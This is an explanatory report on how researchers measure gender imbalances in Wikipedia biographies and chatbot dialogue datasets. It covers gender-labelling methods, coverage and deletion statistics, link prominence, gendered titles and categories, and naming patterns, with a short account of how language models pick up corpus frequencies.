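# Gender imbalances in how Wikipedia and dialogue datasets describe people

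## The datasets and how gender is counted in them

A gender imbalance is a measurable difference in how often or in what way a text presents women and men. The term applies whether or not the difference is unfair, and regardless of who caused it. Researchers have looked for such imbalances in Wikipedia, whose biographies are mostly about men, and in dialogue datasets for training chatbots.

*Men Are Elected, Women Are Married* (Sun and Peng, 2021) studies which life events Wikipedia reports for women and for men. It introduces the subject with the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers, who eloped in 1930 and whose marriage was annulled the next year. Their Wikipedia articles told the story in much the same words, but Young's had it under "Career" and Withers's had it under "Personal Life".

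One pair is weak evidence, since any editor can put a paragraph in an odd place. To test for a pattern, researchers need a large body of text, a way to tell which people in it are women, and a rule for counting.

### The texts

Volunteers write and revise Wikipedia's biographies. Some studies use every biography in a language edition. Sun and Peng used biographies of celebrities in eight occupations, including acting, writing and cooking, so their results do not cover Wikipedia as a whole.

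LIGHT is a fantasy text adventure that Facebook AI Research built to study dialogue. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote almost all of it, as Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*. Workers received a type of place, such as a graveyard or a bazaar, and wrote a location and a list of characters who might be there. For each character, a worker then wrote a persona, a first-person description of three to five sentences. The gravedigger, for example, is badly paid and lonely and would like to talk to someone living. Pairs of workers then took a character each and talked in role. The researchers used the resulting 1,755 characters and 10,777 dialogues to train models to speak and act in keeping with a scene.

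The persona idea came from an earlier collection, Persona-Chat, which has no fantasy setting. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote 1,155 personas, according to *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). Pairs of workers then drew one each at random and got to know each other in character. Persona-Chat became the training data for a chatbot competition, ConvAI2, and researchers now often call the data ConvAI2 too. The organisers wanted bots that could ask and answer personal questions consistently, as they explain in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019).

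*Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018) pairs two workers. One, the "apprentice", chats out of curiosity, while the other, the "wizard", sees passages from Wikipedia and picks a sentence on which to base each reply. The dialogues are meant to train a model that can take the wizard's place. The training set has 18,430 dialogues on 1,365 topics, according to *Augmenting Transformers with KNN-Based Composite Memory for Dialogue* (2020).

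The text in the last two collections was not written for research. *OpenSubtitles2016* (Lison and Tiedemann, 2016) gathered 2.6 billion sentences of film and television subtitles in 60 languages and aligned them across languages, which makes them useful for training translation systems. Dialogue researchers use the English lines as conversation. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) describes an archive of 5.6 billion comments that Reddit users wrote for one another from June 2005 to April 2019. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) trained a model on 1.5 billion comments by having it write the next comment in a thread.

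### What a language model takes from text

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. Pretraining is this process applied to a very large body of ordinary text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a corpus of openly licensed writing, defines it this way.

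The size of the adjustment depends on a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that in some corpus "she" follows the words "The nurse said that" nine times in ten and "he" follows them once. If the model gives "she" the probability p and "he" the rest, its average penalty is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.9. The penalty is the same whether that frequency reflects who works as a nurse or only what writers tend to assume.

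In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained a small model on a corpus of about 100 million words. Words for men and boys made up 2.07% of the corpus, and words for women and girls 1.03%. Throughout training, they tested whether the model preferred sentences that matched stereotypes about gender and other traits to sentences that contradicted those stereotypes. The preference appeared early and then levelled off, while general language ability improved more gradually. They read the early rise as a sign that the preference comes from imbalances and stereotypes in the corpus, which is plausible, though the timing alone does not prove it.

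Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions and follows instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI published in full. The developers pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then continued with 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and question answering, plus a stage of long documents. In post-training, the model imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and then practised on tasks with a reward for success. Gender imbalance can enter at any of these stages, and a later stage can weaken or hide an imbalance introduced earlier.

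Dialogue researchers in 2019 and 2020 took a model already trained on Reddit and trained it further, or "fine-tuned" it, on a small collection such as LIGHT. A few thousand dialogues could then have a large effect on the model's responses.

### Wikipedia and LIGHT in current training data

Wikipedia has been a regular part of pretraining data for years, and *MegaWika 2* (2025) traces its use through published training recipes. Companies still want Wikipedia's content. In January 2026, Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026) reported that Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had joined Amazon, Google and Meta as customers of the Wikimedia Foundation's bulk content service. It is not clear from such contracts how much of the text is used in training.

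Wikipedia's share of training data varies widely among the models whose developers publish it. BERT, an influential Google model from 2018, was trained only on Wikipedia and books, about three billion tokens in total. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 2.51 billion of 5.93 trillion tokens, or 0.04%. Web pages that copy or paraphrase Wikipedia probably raise the real figure, by an unknown amount. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a 60-billion-token mixture, assembled for experiments on small models, that is 6.0% Wikipedia and 11.9% Reddit.

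*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) states that developers give Wikipedia more weight than ordinary web pages in most mixtures. Olmo 3's developers gave it little or no extra weight. Its share of the final mixture is about the same as its share of the source pool, whereas they used their code and mathematics sources two to four times over. But Ettinger and colleagues say that small, valuable sources may help more in the stage after pretraining, and *MegaWika 2* notes that some recent developers have put Wikipedia into a final stage for similar reasons. The 0.04% share is therefore not enough to determine how much influence Wikipedia has.

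Brazilek and colleagues tried to measure that influence directly. They took passages on animal welfare that a group of volunteers had added to Wikipedia in 125 edits, and trained a small model further on 118 of them. The model's perplexity on similar text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, fell from 11.9 to 8.4. The experiment confirms that a model adopts the emphasis of its training text. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the same edits scattered among trillions of other tokens. One of the three authors also belongs to the editing group.

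LIGHT is a small research dataset. Its dialogues total roughly 2.6 million words, while Microsoft (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, about ten million times as much text. LIGHT is therefore unlikely to shape a current commercial chatbot, but it is useful as a test case because the researchers knew who wrote it and how, found that 73% of its gendered words are male, and could retrain a model on altered versions to see what changed.

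### Assigning gender

Few of these texts record anyone's gender, so researchers have to infer it. The simplest method is to count pronouns. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) extracted biographies from Wikipedia with software that recognises names, counted "he", "she" and "they" on each page, and gave every paragraph the label of its page. A paragraph about a woman's father therefore counts as text about a woman. They labelled Wizard of Wikipedia in a similar way and meant to keep only conversations about people, but the samples on the dataset's Hugging Face download page include a worse error, a greeting about the martial art Krav Maga labelled "male".

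Wikidata, the database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, has a field for a person's sex or gender that allows more than two values. Researchers who link biographies to Wikidata can use this field instead of guessing gender from the text. But volunteers and their software fill it in, and they don't necessarily rely on anything the person has said. Some entries are empty.

Names can also indicate gender. For OpenSubtitles, the 2020 team looked for family words such as "daughter" in a character's name or description, and otherwise consulted lists of how many American girls and boys received each name each year from 1880 to 2018. Such lists work poorly for names from other countries and for names that parents give to both girls and boys. The gender associated with a name can also change over time. Leslie, for example, was once mostly a boy's name in the United States and later mostly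 a girl's. To decide who a line addresses, the team assumed that the next character to speak was the listener, which can fail when three people share a scene.

For LIGHT and ConvAI2, human annotators read each persona and chose female, male or neutral. This is probably the most careful method, but it depends on how much information the persona contains. About two thirds of the ConvAI2 personas contain no indication of gender. In LIGHT, annotators could not tell from the gravedigger's persona that he is a man, though a separate description of the character uses "he". Dinan, Fan and colleagues, who ran this annotation, warn in *Queens are Powerful too* (2019) that annotators may have assumed a gender where none was given and so widened the measured gap. Annotators are also not a cross-section of the public. When the team later hired crowdworkers to write test sentences, 67% reported that they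 were men and 18% that they were women.

Where no clue was available, the 2020 team used a trained classifier to label the gender of the person a line was about. In one ConvAI2 line, the speaker plans to do some cheetah chasing to stay in shape. With only two options, the classifier chose "male" with a score of 0.65, so a count based on the two-way labels would treat the line as being about a man, though it mentions none. When "neutral" was added as a third option, the classifier chose it with a score of 0.45.

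Most studies nonetheless cover only women and men. Sun and Peng say they found too little material online about people of other genders. English lists of gendered words also come in male and female pairs. Dinan and colleagues added "neutral" and "unknown" labels in the 2020 work, but the neutral label covers both non-binary people and beings that have no gender, such as a magic tree. They thought untrained crowdworkers could not reliably make finer distinctions. Results from these datasets therefore provide almost no evidence about how texts treat non-binary people.

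### Counting gendered words

Much of the dialogue research doesn't label people but counts words from a fixed list that state gender outright, such as "she", "king" and "mother". The version of the list that Hugging Face distributes has 222 pairs, such as "countryman" and "countrywoman". The male share of all gendered words counted is called "male bias" in the dialogue papers. In ConvAI2 it is 50.05%, almost exactly even.

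The method is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it has limits. It doesn't separate the speaker's gender from that of the person being discussed, so a woman who mentions her father adds a male word. The figure can also be based on a very small share of the text. In Wizard of Wikipedia, fewer than one word in a thousand is on the list. Word lists also miss much of what distinguishes texts about women from texts about men. When Dinan and colleagues deleted all listed words and all names from Wikipedia biographies, a classifier still recognised 82% of the passages about men and 83% of those about women.

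### When a difference is objectionable

All these methods find statistical differences. Dinan and colleagues say they use "bias" only for such differences, and acknowledge that many people use the word for socially objectionable disparities. Trhlik and colleagues instead adopt a definition of bias as a systematic pattern that reinforces social inequality and so does harm.

"Pregnant" is among the adjectives most typical of women's biographies on Wikipedia, a statistical difference that few people would object to. But no difference between Young's and Withers's lives can explain why her article treats their marriage as part of her career and his does not, because it is the same marriage. Most cases fall somewhere between these two. Dinan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a female character who wants to follow in her father's footsteps. They see no problem in one such sentence, but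 they do see one if a dataset defines its female characters mainly through men. Deciding whether a dataset does this requires both counting such sentences and judging what the count means.

It also matters what researchers count. An encyclopedia could have equal numbers of women and men and still file the women's marriages under their careers. Studies of Wikipedia and dialogue therefore ask four separate questions:

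- Who appears? For an encyclopedia, this means who has an article at all. For a game, it means how many of the characters are women.
- How do writers name them? Withers's article calls Young an "actress", and hers calls him an "actor". Titles and category names can likewise state gender for one sex and leave it unsaid for the other.
- What do writers say of them? The placing of the marriage belongs here, as do the adjectives and verbs that go with women and with men.
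- Who speaks, and to whom? An encyclopedia article has no characters in conversation, so this question arises mainly for dialogue, where a worker writes lines for a queen or a gravedigger and a model later learns to talk like them.

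## How many women and men Wikipedia covers

On 20 June 2026 the English Wikipedia had 2,135,812 biographies, and 435,186 of them, or 20.38%, were about women. The count comes from WikiProject Women in Red, whose volunteers write missing biographies of women. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) reported a share of 15.5% in data from 2014. Of the 20 language editions it compared, German had the smallest share, 13.2%, and Korean the largest, 22.6%.

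These figures are the raw share of women. They don't show how many of the women who qualify for an article have one, or whether a woman must be better known than a man to get one. If only a fifth of the people who qualify were women, an encyclopedia that covered everyone who qualified would still have a raw share of 20%. Under Wikipedia's guidelines, a person qualifies as "notable" if several reliable published sources, independent of that person, have covered them in some depth.

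### Why the raw share moves slowly

In 2025 the English edition gained 64,114 biographies after deletions, and 18,164 of those (28%) were about women. That is higher than their share of existing biographies, but it raised the overall share by only 0.26 percentage points. If every later year were like 2025, women would reach 25% of biographies in the early 2070s, and their share could never pass 28%.

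Much of the imbalance among younger people comes from sport. Women in Red publishes Andrew Gray's 2023 breakdown of biographies of living people. Women made up 24.5% of those born in the 1990s, but 50.5% when athletes were left out. Athletes accounted for about 85% of the biographies in this age group, and only a fifth of them were women. Sport explains much less of the imbalance among older people. Among those born in the 1940s, leaving out athletes raised women's share only from 19.3% to 22.7%.

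Women make up a smaller share of Wikipedia biographies among people born longer ago. In *Survival of the Notable*, Huq and Ciampaglia (2024) assembled nearly two million English Wikipedia biographies and found that women made up 24.9% of living people but 11.9% of those born before 1907. Some of this difference must reflect who could hold office, publish or command an army in earlier centuries. To find out whether Wikipedia adds to the imbalance, researchers need to know who could have had an article but doesn't.

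### Coverage compared with other lists

One approach is to take a list of notable people from somewhere else and look each of them up. Reagle and Rhue (2011), in *Gender Bias in Wikipedia and Britannica*, did this for Wikipedia and the online Encyclopædia Britannica. Their largest list was the Chambers Biographical Dictionary, with 18,495 names, about 12% of them women. They also drew 1,000 names at random from American National Biography Online. In June 2010, these percentages of people had no article:

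| Source list | Women missing from Wikipedia | Men missing from Wikipedia | Women missing from Britannica | Men missing from Britannica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chambers | 11% | 5% | 44% | 29% |
| American National Biography | 31% | 17% | 63% | 69% |

Wikipedia had articles on far more of these women than Britannica did, but Reagle and Rhue concluded that Wikipedia's omissions were more skewed toward women. For the Chambers names, that is true of the ratio but not of the gap in percentage points. A woman was about twice as likely as a man to be missing from Wikipedia and one and a half times as likely to be missing from Britannica, but the gap was 6 percentage points in Wikipedia and 15 in Britannica. The American list supports their conclusion by either measure, because Britannica left out a larger proportion of the men on it than of the women.

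They also pooled names from four lists in a regression that allowed for differences between the lists. A man's estimated odds of having a Wikipedia article were about twice a woman's. For Britannica, they were about 1.2 times a woman's, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, searched six language editions for the people on three other lists. They found instead that most editions covered a slightly higher share of the women than of the men, but the differences were not statistically significant.

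A biased list could hide a gap in coverage, however. Suppose an encyclopedia covers everyone who is very famous, half of the less famous men and a quarter of the less famous women. A test using a list of 100 men, half of them very famous, and 20 women, all very famous, would show coverage of 75% for the men and 100% for the women. The test would miss the encyclopedia's worse coverage of less famous women because the list's compilers had already left them out.

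Wagner and colleagues raised this problem themselves, and chose lists with little overlap, hoping that any bias would differ between them. But two of the three lists depend on Wikipedia. Pantheon contains only people with articles in more than 25 language editions, so a woman whom Wikipedia omits cannot be on it. Freebase, the largest, took some of its data from Wikipedia. The remaining list, from Charles Murray's 2003 book *Human Accomplishment*, has 4,002 people, only 88 of them women.

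A list of everyone in a profession is better for this purpose, since nobody has to be famous to be on it. Several researchers have used such lists for academics. Adams, Brückner and Naslund studied sociologists in the United States and found that women were less likely to have an article than men with similar citation impact, according to a review in Huq, Shaw and colleagues (2019), *Special issue on gender gap and gender bias research*. Venus (2024), in *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia*, reports that among actively publishing economists, women were 53% less likely than men to have an entry. Most of that gap was associated with differences in their careers. After Venus controlled for measures of notability, 9% remained, and that gap later closed as editors from gender-equality initiatives added more women.

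The gender gap in Wikipedia coverage has reversed among biologists at leading research universities in the United States. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar listed all 2,104 women and 3,721 men with tenured or tenure-track biology posts at these universities. According to a summary of their results in *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026), women were significantly less likely than men to have an article until 2018, but 25% more likely by 2024. *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have a Wikipedia Biography* (WIA Report, 2026) reports that 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had one. These totals understate the difference between colleagues of equal rank, because women are more common in junior posts, where few people of either gender have an article. Among associate professors, 3.13% of women and 0.87% of men had one, and the difference was even larger among full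 professors.

Bayer and Czarking0 also describe a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, women were more likely than men to have an article on German Wikipedia, after accounting for publications, press coverage and other factors. In other subjects, gender made no difference.

Reagle and Rhue's result is therefore out of date for at least some professions. It is unclear how far the newer results extend. Academics are easy to list and editing campaigns have particularly targeted them, so results for biology professors are a poor guide to the coverage of other groups, such as footballers or bishops.

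### Whether women face a higher bar

It is difficult to observe how notable someone must be to get a Wikipedia article, because people who fall short don't have one. In a 2016 study, Wagner and colleagues tried to infer this from the people who do have articles. They reasoned that if editors demand more of women, the women left out will be the less well-known ones. The women with articles will then be better known on average than the men, and women will be scarcest among the less well-known people with articles. They called this a glass ceiling, after the invisible barrier that keeps women out of senior jobs.

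Wagner and colleagues measured fame by counting how many language editions had an article about each person. They called people with an article in only one language "local heroes". Among the people born since 1900, this group includes 45% of the men and 40% of the women. To estimate the ratio of men to women expected by chance, they shuffled the gender labels among the biographies, which gave 4.94 men for every woman in this group. The real ratio was 5.62, about 14% higher. Among people with articles in many languages, the ratio was lower, as the glass-ceiling idea predicts.

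Occupation or age could produce the same pattern, so Wagner and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the number of editions from a person's gender, profession and decade of birth. Across all birth years, women appeared in 1.13 times as many editions as men with the same profession and decade of birth. Women born since 1900 still appeared in more editions than men when analyzed separately, but women born earlier appeared in slightly fewer. Wagner and colleagues do not claim a glass ceiling for the earlier group.

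Google search data gave weak support for this. In a random sample of about 5,000 people born in the twentieth century, the women attracted a noticeable volume of searches in an average of 1.93 countries or regions, and the men in 1.51. The median was zero for both. The comparison did not control for profession or year of birth, and women on Wikipedia tend to have been born more recently than the men.

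Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations for the pattern and don't choose between them. Most editors are men and may favour men. Men may also be more likely to write articles about themselves. Or the sources may be biased, if newspapers and books cover women of minor fame less. In that case, editors could apply the same rule to everyone and still produce the pattern.

Women could also have a higher average without facing a higher bar. Suppose editors accept anyone with five newspaper profiles. If more of the women are film actors, known in many countries, and more of the men are local politicians, the women will appear in more languages even though everyone met the same standard. Allowing for profession reduces this problem, but the categories are broad and their effects are far larger than gender's. Philosophers appeared in 4.70 times as many editions as people in the regression's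 baseline category, and journalists in 0.37 times as many.

*Traces Of Unequal Entry Requirement For Illustrious People On Wikipedia* examines the links between biographies. It reports that women had articles only when they had more significant connections to the rest of the network than men did, and that this gap was narrowing.

The study of biology professors suggests the opposite. Among those with articles, the women had fewer publications and citations than the men and had started publishing more recently. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar suggest that Wikipedia now requires more research output from men. But these averages can mislead too, because women on biology faculties are more junior as a group, so the women with articles might have shorter careers even if Wikipedia held both sexes to the same standard. The comparisons within each rank are better evidence that women in this field can now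 get an article more easily than men.

### Nominations for deletion

After an article is created, any editor can propose deleting it. Other editors then discuss the proposal for about a week, usually arguing over the subject's notability, and an administrator decides whether to delete the article, keep it or merge it into another.

*Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) examined 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. Women were the subjects of 17% to 18% of all biographies in that period, but of more than 25% of those nominated each month. Editors kept about 25% of the nominated articles about women and 17% of those about men. Tripodi concluded that editors too readily judge notable women to be non-notable. Volunteers she interviewed described having to guard articles they had just written.

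Bayer (2021) criticised this analysis in *Gender bias and statistical fallacies, disinformation and mutual intelligibility*, an article in the *Signpost*, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors. He compared the analysis to a case at the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. The apparent bias disappeared on closer analysis, because women had applied in greater numbers to departments that turned most people away. Tripodi's comparison similarly did not account for other differences between the articles. Bayer also pointed out that the higher survival rate may mean either that the nominations were unfair to women or that the final decisions were lenient towards them.

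Article age is one difference that matters, because nominations are most common soon after an article appears. About 26% of the biographies Wikipedia gained from 2017 to 2019 were about women, according to Women in Red's yearly totals. If editors mostly nominate new articles, a women's share of nominated biographies a little over 25% would be roughly in line with no bias.

Tripodi's opening example is also weaker than it looks. Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia article when she shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Tripodi describes how editors had removed a page about her in 2014, soon after it was created. Bayer notes that the page's history lists copyright infringement as the reason.

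Huq and Ciampaglia accounted for the age of articles using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. They followed 1,975,779 biographies, each from its creation until November 2023. The model estimates a hazard, the rate at which editors nominate articles that have reached a given age without a nomination, as λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …). Here λ₀ is the rate for a baseline article of age t, and each x is a characteristic of the article or its subject. The β for being a woman was 0.23, and e^0.23 is about 1.26, so editors nominated women's biographies at a rate 26% higher than men's of the same age. The model also controlled for whether the subject was living, recently dead or historical, and for the year the article was created.

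This is stronger evidence than Tripodi's, though it doesn't explain the difference. The model doesn't account for the subject's occupation, the quality of the sources or the experience of the person who wrote the article. Newcomers wrote some of the women's biographies at training events, and a beginner's article may attract more challenges whatever its subject.

Editors deleted 45.9% of the articles about women that were nominated for deletion and 52.4% of those about men. Discussions that ended in deletion took longer when the biography was of a woman. Huq and Ciampaglia take this to suggest that the discussions correct some hasty nominations. Their interpretation is close to Tripodi's view and open to Bayer's objection.

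Huq and Ciampaglia also looked at articles that editors merged into another article or replaced with a link to one. The other article was a man's biography for about 20% of the women, while it was a woman's biography for less than 2% of the men. The larger number of men's biographies does not account for this difference, which was far greater than when they shuffled the types of destination at random.

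Adams and colleagues examined about 6,300 deletion discussions about academics and found that women were no more likely than men to lose their articles, as Tripodi acknowledges. Worku and colleagues, whose work Huq and Ciampaglia summarise, found no systematic bias in decisions about articles of interest to women and to men. Both studies concern the decision, whereas Huq and Ciampaglia measured a disadvantage earlier, at nomination, so the results are compatible.

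Another dispute is whether editors apply the notability rules evenly. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi argue in *"Too Soon" to Count?* that they do not. The researchers scored the news presence of 843 academics whose articles had been nominated for deletion. Among white men, those who kept their articles had significantly higher scores than those who lost them. There was no significant difference among white women or among people of colour, which the researchers took to mean that media coverage helps only white men.

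XOR'easter and Bayer (2023) object in *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions* that editors do not judge academics this way. The guideline for academics relies on citations, major awards and senior positions, and Wikipedia's advice pages warn against counting search results. The sample is also a problem because it had only 69 women of colour, compared with 419 white men. The median scores of kept and deleted articles were further apart for the women of colour than for the white men, but in such a small group a large difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

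Deletion can explain very little of women's raw share of biographies. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, editors had nominated only 5.5% of women's biographies and 4.0% of men's for deletion. Removing every biography deleted through these nominations lowers women's share from 19.8% to 19.7%. The data miss many deleted articles and don't measure how many articles discouraged volunteers never wrote, but most of the gap must still come from who gets an article in the first place.

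### Links between biographies

Readers often reach a biography by following a link, and search engines use links to decide which pages to show first. Wagner and colleagues therefore asked in 2016 how prominent women were in the network of links between English biographies. They measured prominence with PageRank, which gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. One can think of a reader who keeps clicking links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the proportion of time this reader spends there. For a page p,

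PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where N is the number of pages, d is the probability of following a link instead of jumping, and the sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, so a page with many links passes only a little of its score along each one.

The network had 700,706 biographies and about 4.2 million links. Wagner and colleagues ranked the biographies by score and calculated women's share of the top 10, the top 100 and so on. If gender made no difference to prominence, that share should stay close to women's share of the whole group. Among people born since 1900, women made up 16.8% of all biographies and a smaller share at every cut-off. Among people born earlier, women made up 7.8% of all biographies. Their share was lower than that down to about the top 1,000 and higher at larger cut-offs.

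A network's structure alone can produce uneven rankings, since a few pages attract a great many links. To test for this, Wagner and colleagues built randomised networks. In one, they scattered all the links at random. In another, they swapped the ends of links so that every page kept its number of incoming and outgoing links but had different neighbours. In a third, they imitated how pages form tight clusters and assigned gender at random. Among people born before 1900, women's share approached 7.8% sooner in these networks than in the real one.

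Wagner and colleagues conclude that editors favour men when they create links. Their comparison with randomised networks rules out some structural explanations, but randomising the links also removes the historical connections between people. A biography of a nineteenth-century general will link to the ministers he served and the commanders he fought, nearly all of them men, regardless of the editor's views on women. Separating editors' preferences from the facts of their subjects' lives would require comparing the links on biographies of women and men with the same occupation and period.

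## How people are named and when gender is marked

Marking means stating gender in a name, title or category for one gender and leaving it unsaid for the other. For example, an encyclopedia might title its article about the women's team "women's national football team" and its article about the men's team "national football team", leaving readers to assume that the players are men.

When only one name in a male-female pair states gender, a count of gendered words misses the other. Suppose nine articles about men's teams have titles that don't mention gender, and a tenth article has "women's" in its title. The only gendered word in the ten titles is "women's", so the male share of gendered words is 0%, although nine of the articles are about men. To detect marking, researchers have to compare the two names in each pair.

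In *Assessing Gender Bias in Wikipedia* (proceedings of *The 3rd Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, 2021), Agnieszka Falenska and Özlem Çetinoğlu studied gender marking in English Wikipedia titles on all subjects, not just biographies. They took titles containing words such as "women" or "male" and checked whether Wikipedia had an article on the same concept for the other gender, with that gender stated in its title. Only about half had such a counterpart. Most of the others were about sport or social issues.

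A gendered title may lack a counterpart for several reasons. The men's team may have an article whose title doesn't mention gender, so only the women's title is marked. Editors may not have written the other article yet. Or the subject may have no exact equivalent, as with campaigns for women's right to vote. The half of titles without a counterpart therefore probably overstates how often titles treat one gender as the default.

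### German job titles

In German, almost every job title has a male and a female form, such as "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin" for "teacher". German speakers have traditionally also used the male form for people of mixed or unknown gender, a convention called the generic masculine. An encyclopedia with one article per profession has to choose which form or forms to use in each title.

Zagovora, Flöck and Wagner (2017), in *(Weitergeleitet von Journalistin)*, examined how editors of German Wikipedia had titled articles about professions. The title quotes the notice "redirected from Journalistin", which readers saw if they looked up the word for a female journalist and landed on the article "Journalist". The researchers compared an official list of 4,274 pairs of job titles with Wikipedia and found 885 articles about professions. Of these, 831 had a male title and 25 had a female one. In 214 cases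 the female title redirected to the male one, and in 5 cases the male title redirected to the female one.

Wikipedia usually did not favour the female title for a profession, even when a large majority of its workers were women. About 88% of secretaries in Germany were women, but the Wikipedia article was called "Sekretär", the male form. In a regression, the estimated chance that Wikipedia favoured the female title was 0.1% for a profession with 80% women and 63% for one with 99%. These estimates are shaky because Wikipedia favoured the female title for only six professions.

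Zagovora and colleagues found discussions in which editors had agreed to title articles about professions in the generic masculine to keep navigation simple. The titles are therefore poor evidence of what editors thought about women in any particular job. The titles also match wider usage, since male job titles generally had more Google results than female ones.

The articles' images showed men more often than women, which the generic masculine doesn't explain. Crowdworkers classified 906 images from 345 of the articles. Men were the main subject of 44.8% and women of 12.4%, and most of the rest showed nobody. Even in articles on professions where most workers were women, 38.4% of the images showed men and 20.4% showed women. The articles also named 4,272 men and 813 women. In the median article that named anyone, 98% of the people named were men. For professions with a female majority, the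 median was 88%.

History must account for some of this, since an article about smiths will include old pictures and mention smiths from the past. Zagovora and colleagues did not separate historical people from living ones, so it is unclear how much. They suggest giving every profession a gender-neutral title, with redirects from both gendered forms, but their data give little reason to expect that neutral titles would change the rest of an article. Articles that already had neutral titles contained six times as many images of men as of women, compared with four times as many for articles with male titles, although only 36 titles were neutral.

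### The dispute over "American novelists"

Wikipedia's editors also sort articles into categories, which readers can browse as lists. In April 2013 the novelist Amanda Filipacchi noticed that women were disappearing from the category "American novelists". Editors were moving them to "American women novelists" and leaving the men where they were. They had moved Harriet Beecher Stowe, Louisa May Alcott and Filipacchi herself, among others.

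Filipacchi described this in the *New York Times*, and other writers soon objected. James Gleick's "Wikipedia's Women Problem", in *The New York Review of Books*, quotes the novelist Joyce Carol Oates: "All (male) writers are writers; a (woman) writer is a woman writer."

Gleick traced the crisis to a single editor, who started working through the alphabet on 1 April and reached the D's by the end of the day. The editor denied any sexist motive. He said very large categories are useless for browsing and that editors should split them into smaller ones.

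Other editors had made similar changes earlier. Liz Henry, a Wikipedia editor, doubted that there was a campaign against women. In *journalists dont understand wikipedia sometimes* (2013), a post on her blog Bookmaniac, she wrote that Donna Tartt had never been in the main category. Readers corrected her after checking the page's history, which showed that an editor had moved Tartt to the women's category in October 2012. Another editor had moved Amy Tan from the main category to "American novelists of Asian descent" that September. According to one of Henry's commenters, Filipacchi later found that at least seven editors had taken part.

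Joseph Reagle's *Wikipedia and gendered categories* discussed Wikipedia's guideline, which allowed a category for one gender where gender had "a specific relation to the topic". Reagle doubted that novelists met this condition. Even where a women's category was justified, the guideline said that the women in it should also stay in the general category.

Most editors voted to merge the women's category into the general one. Henry objected that this would make women writers harder to find. A reader looking for Caribbean women writers, for example, would lose the list if editors merged it into "Caribbean writers". In her experience, editors more often deleted women's categories as "ghettoizing". A former librarian replied that a catalogue can list a writer under both general and specific categories. The librarian had listed W. E. B. Du Bois under Black writers, African-American writers and American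 writers, because a reader might look in any of those places.

Meanwhile, a user created the category "American men novelists". Other editors dismissed it as an attempt to make a point, and one of its first two members, P. D. Cacek, was a woman. By 30 April the general category appeared to be complete again. The men's category had 111 pages and the women's had 551, according to a post on MetaFilter, *Madame, it is an old word and each one takes it new* (2013). Counting only those two categories would suggest that about five in six American novelists on Wikipedia were women.

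Wikipedia editors still argue about categories that separate people by gender. In April 2024 they agreed to merge the separate categories for female and male Canadian translators (*Categories for discussion/Log/2024 April 22*, 2024). The proposal would put the women in both "Canadian translators" and "Canadian women writers", and treat the men the same way. Readers could still find the women, but in the broader list of women writers.

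### First names and surnames

Writers can also treat women and men differently in how they refer to individuals. The most detailed figures are for politicians. Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, collected about 10 million comments from July 2018 to December 2019. Stańczak's thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), gives the forms of name that commenters used:

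| Politicians | Surname | Full name | First name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 69.7% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Women | 21.9% | 41.1% | 25.1% |

The remaining mentions used other expressions.

A few famous people may account for part of this gap. Donald Trump received more than a quarter of all mentions of men, and his surname is usually enough to identify him. A commenter who writes "Hillary" may only want to avoid confusion with Bill Clinton. The gap may also reflect errors by the software that matched names to politicians, which identified the right woman only half of the time in a test. If it failed more often when a comment gave just a surname, the true share of surnames for women would be higher than the table shows.

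*Quotegraph* (Čuljak, West and colleagues, 2025) uses quotations in English-language news articles from 2008 to 2020 to record which public figures mentioned which others, and by what name. The analysis controlled for the mentioned person's occupation, nationality, age and prominence, as well as the length and frequency of the name. Women were still about twice as likely as men to be called by their first name. The paper presents this as an example of what researchers can do with the data and leaves the causes for later work. It also cites a 2018 study by Atir and Ferguson, which found that people perceive women as less prominent when others use their first names.

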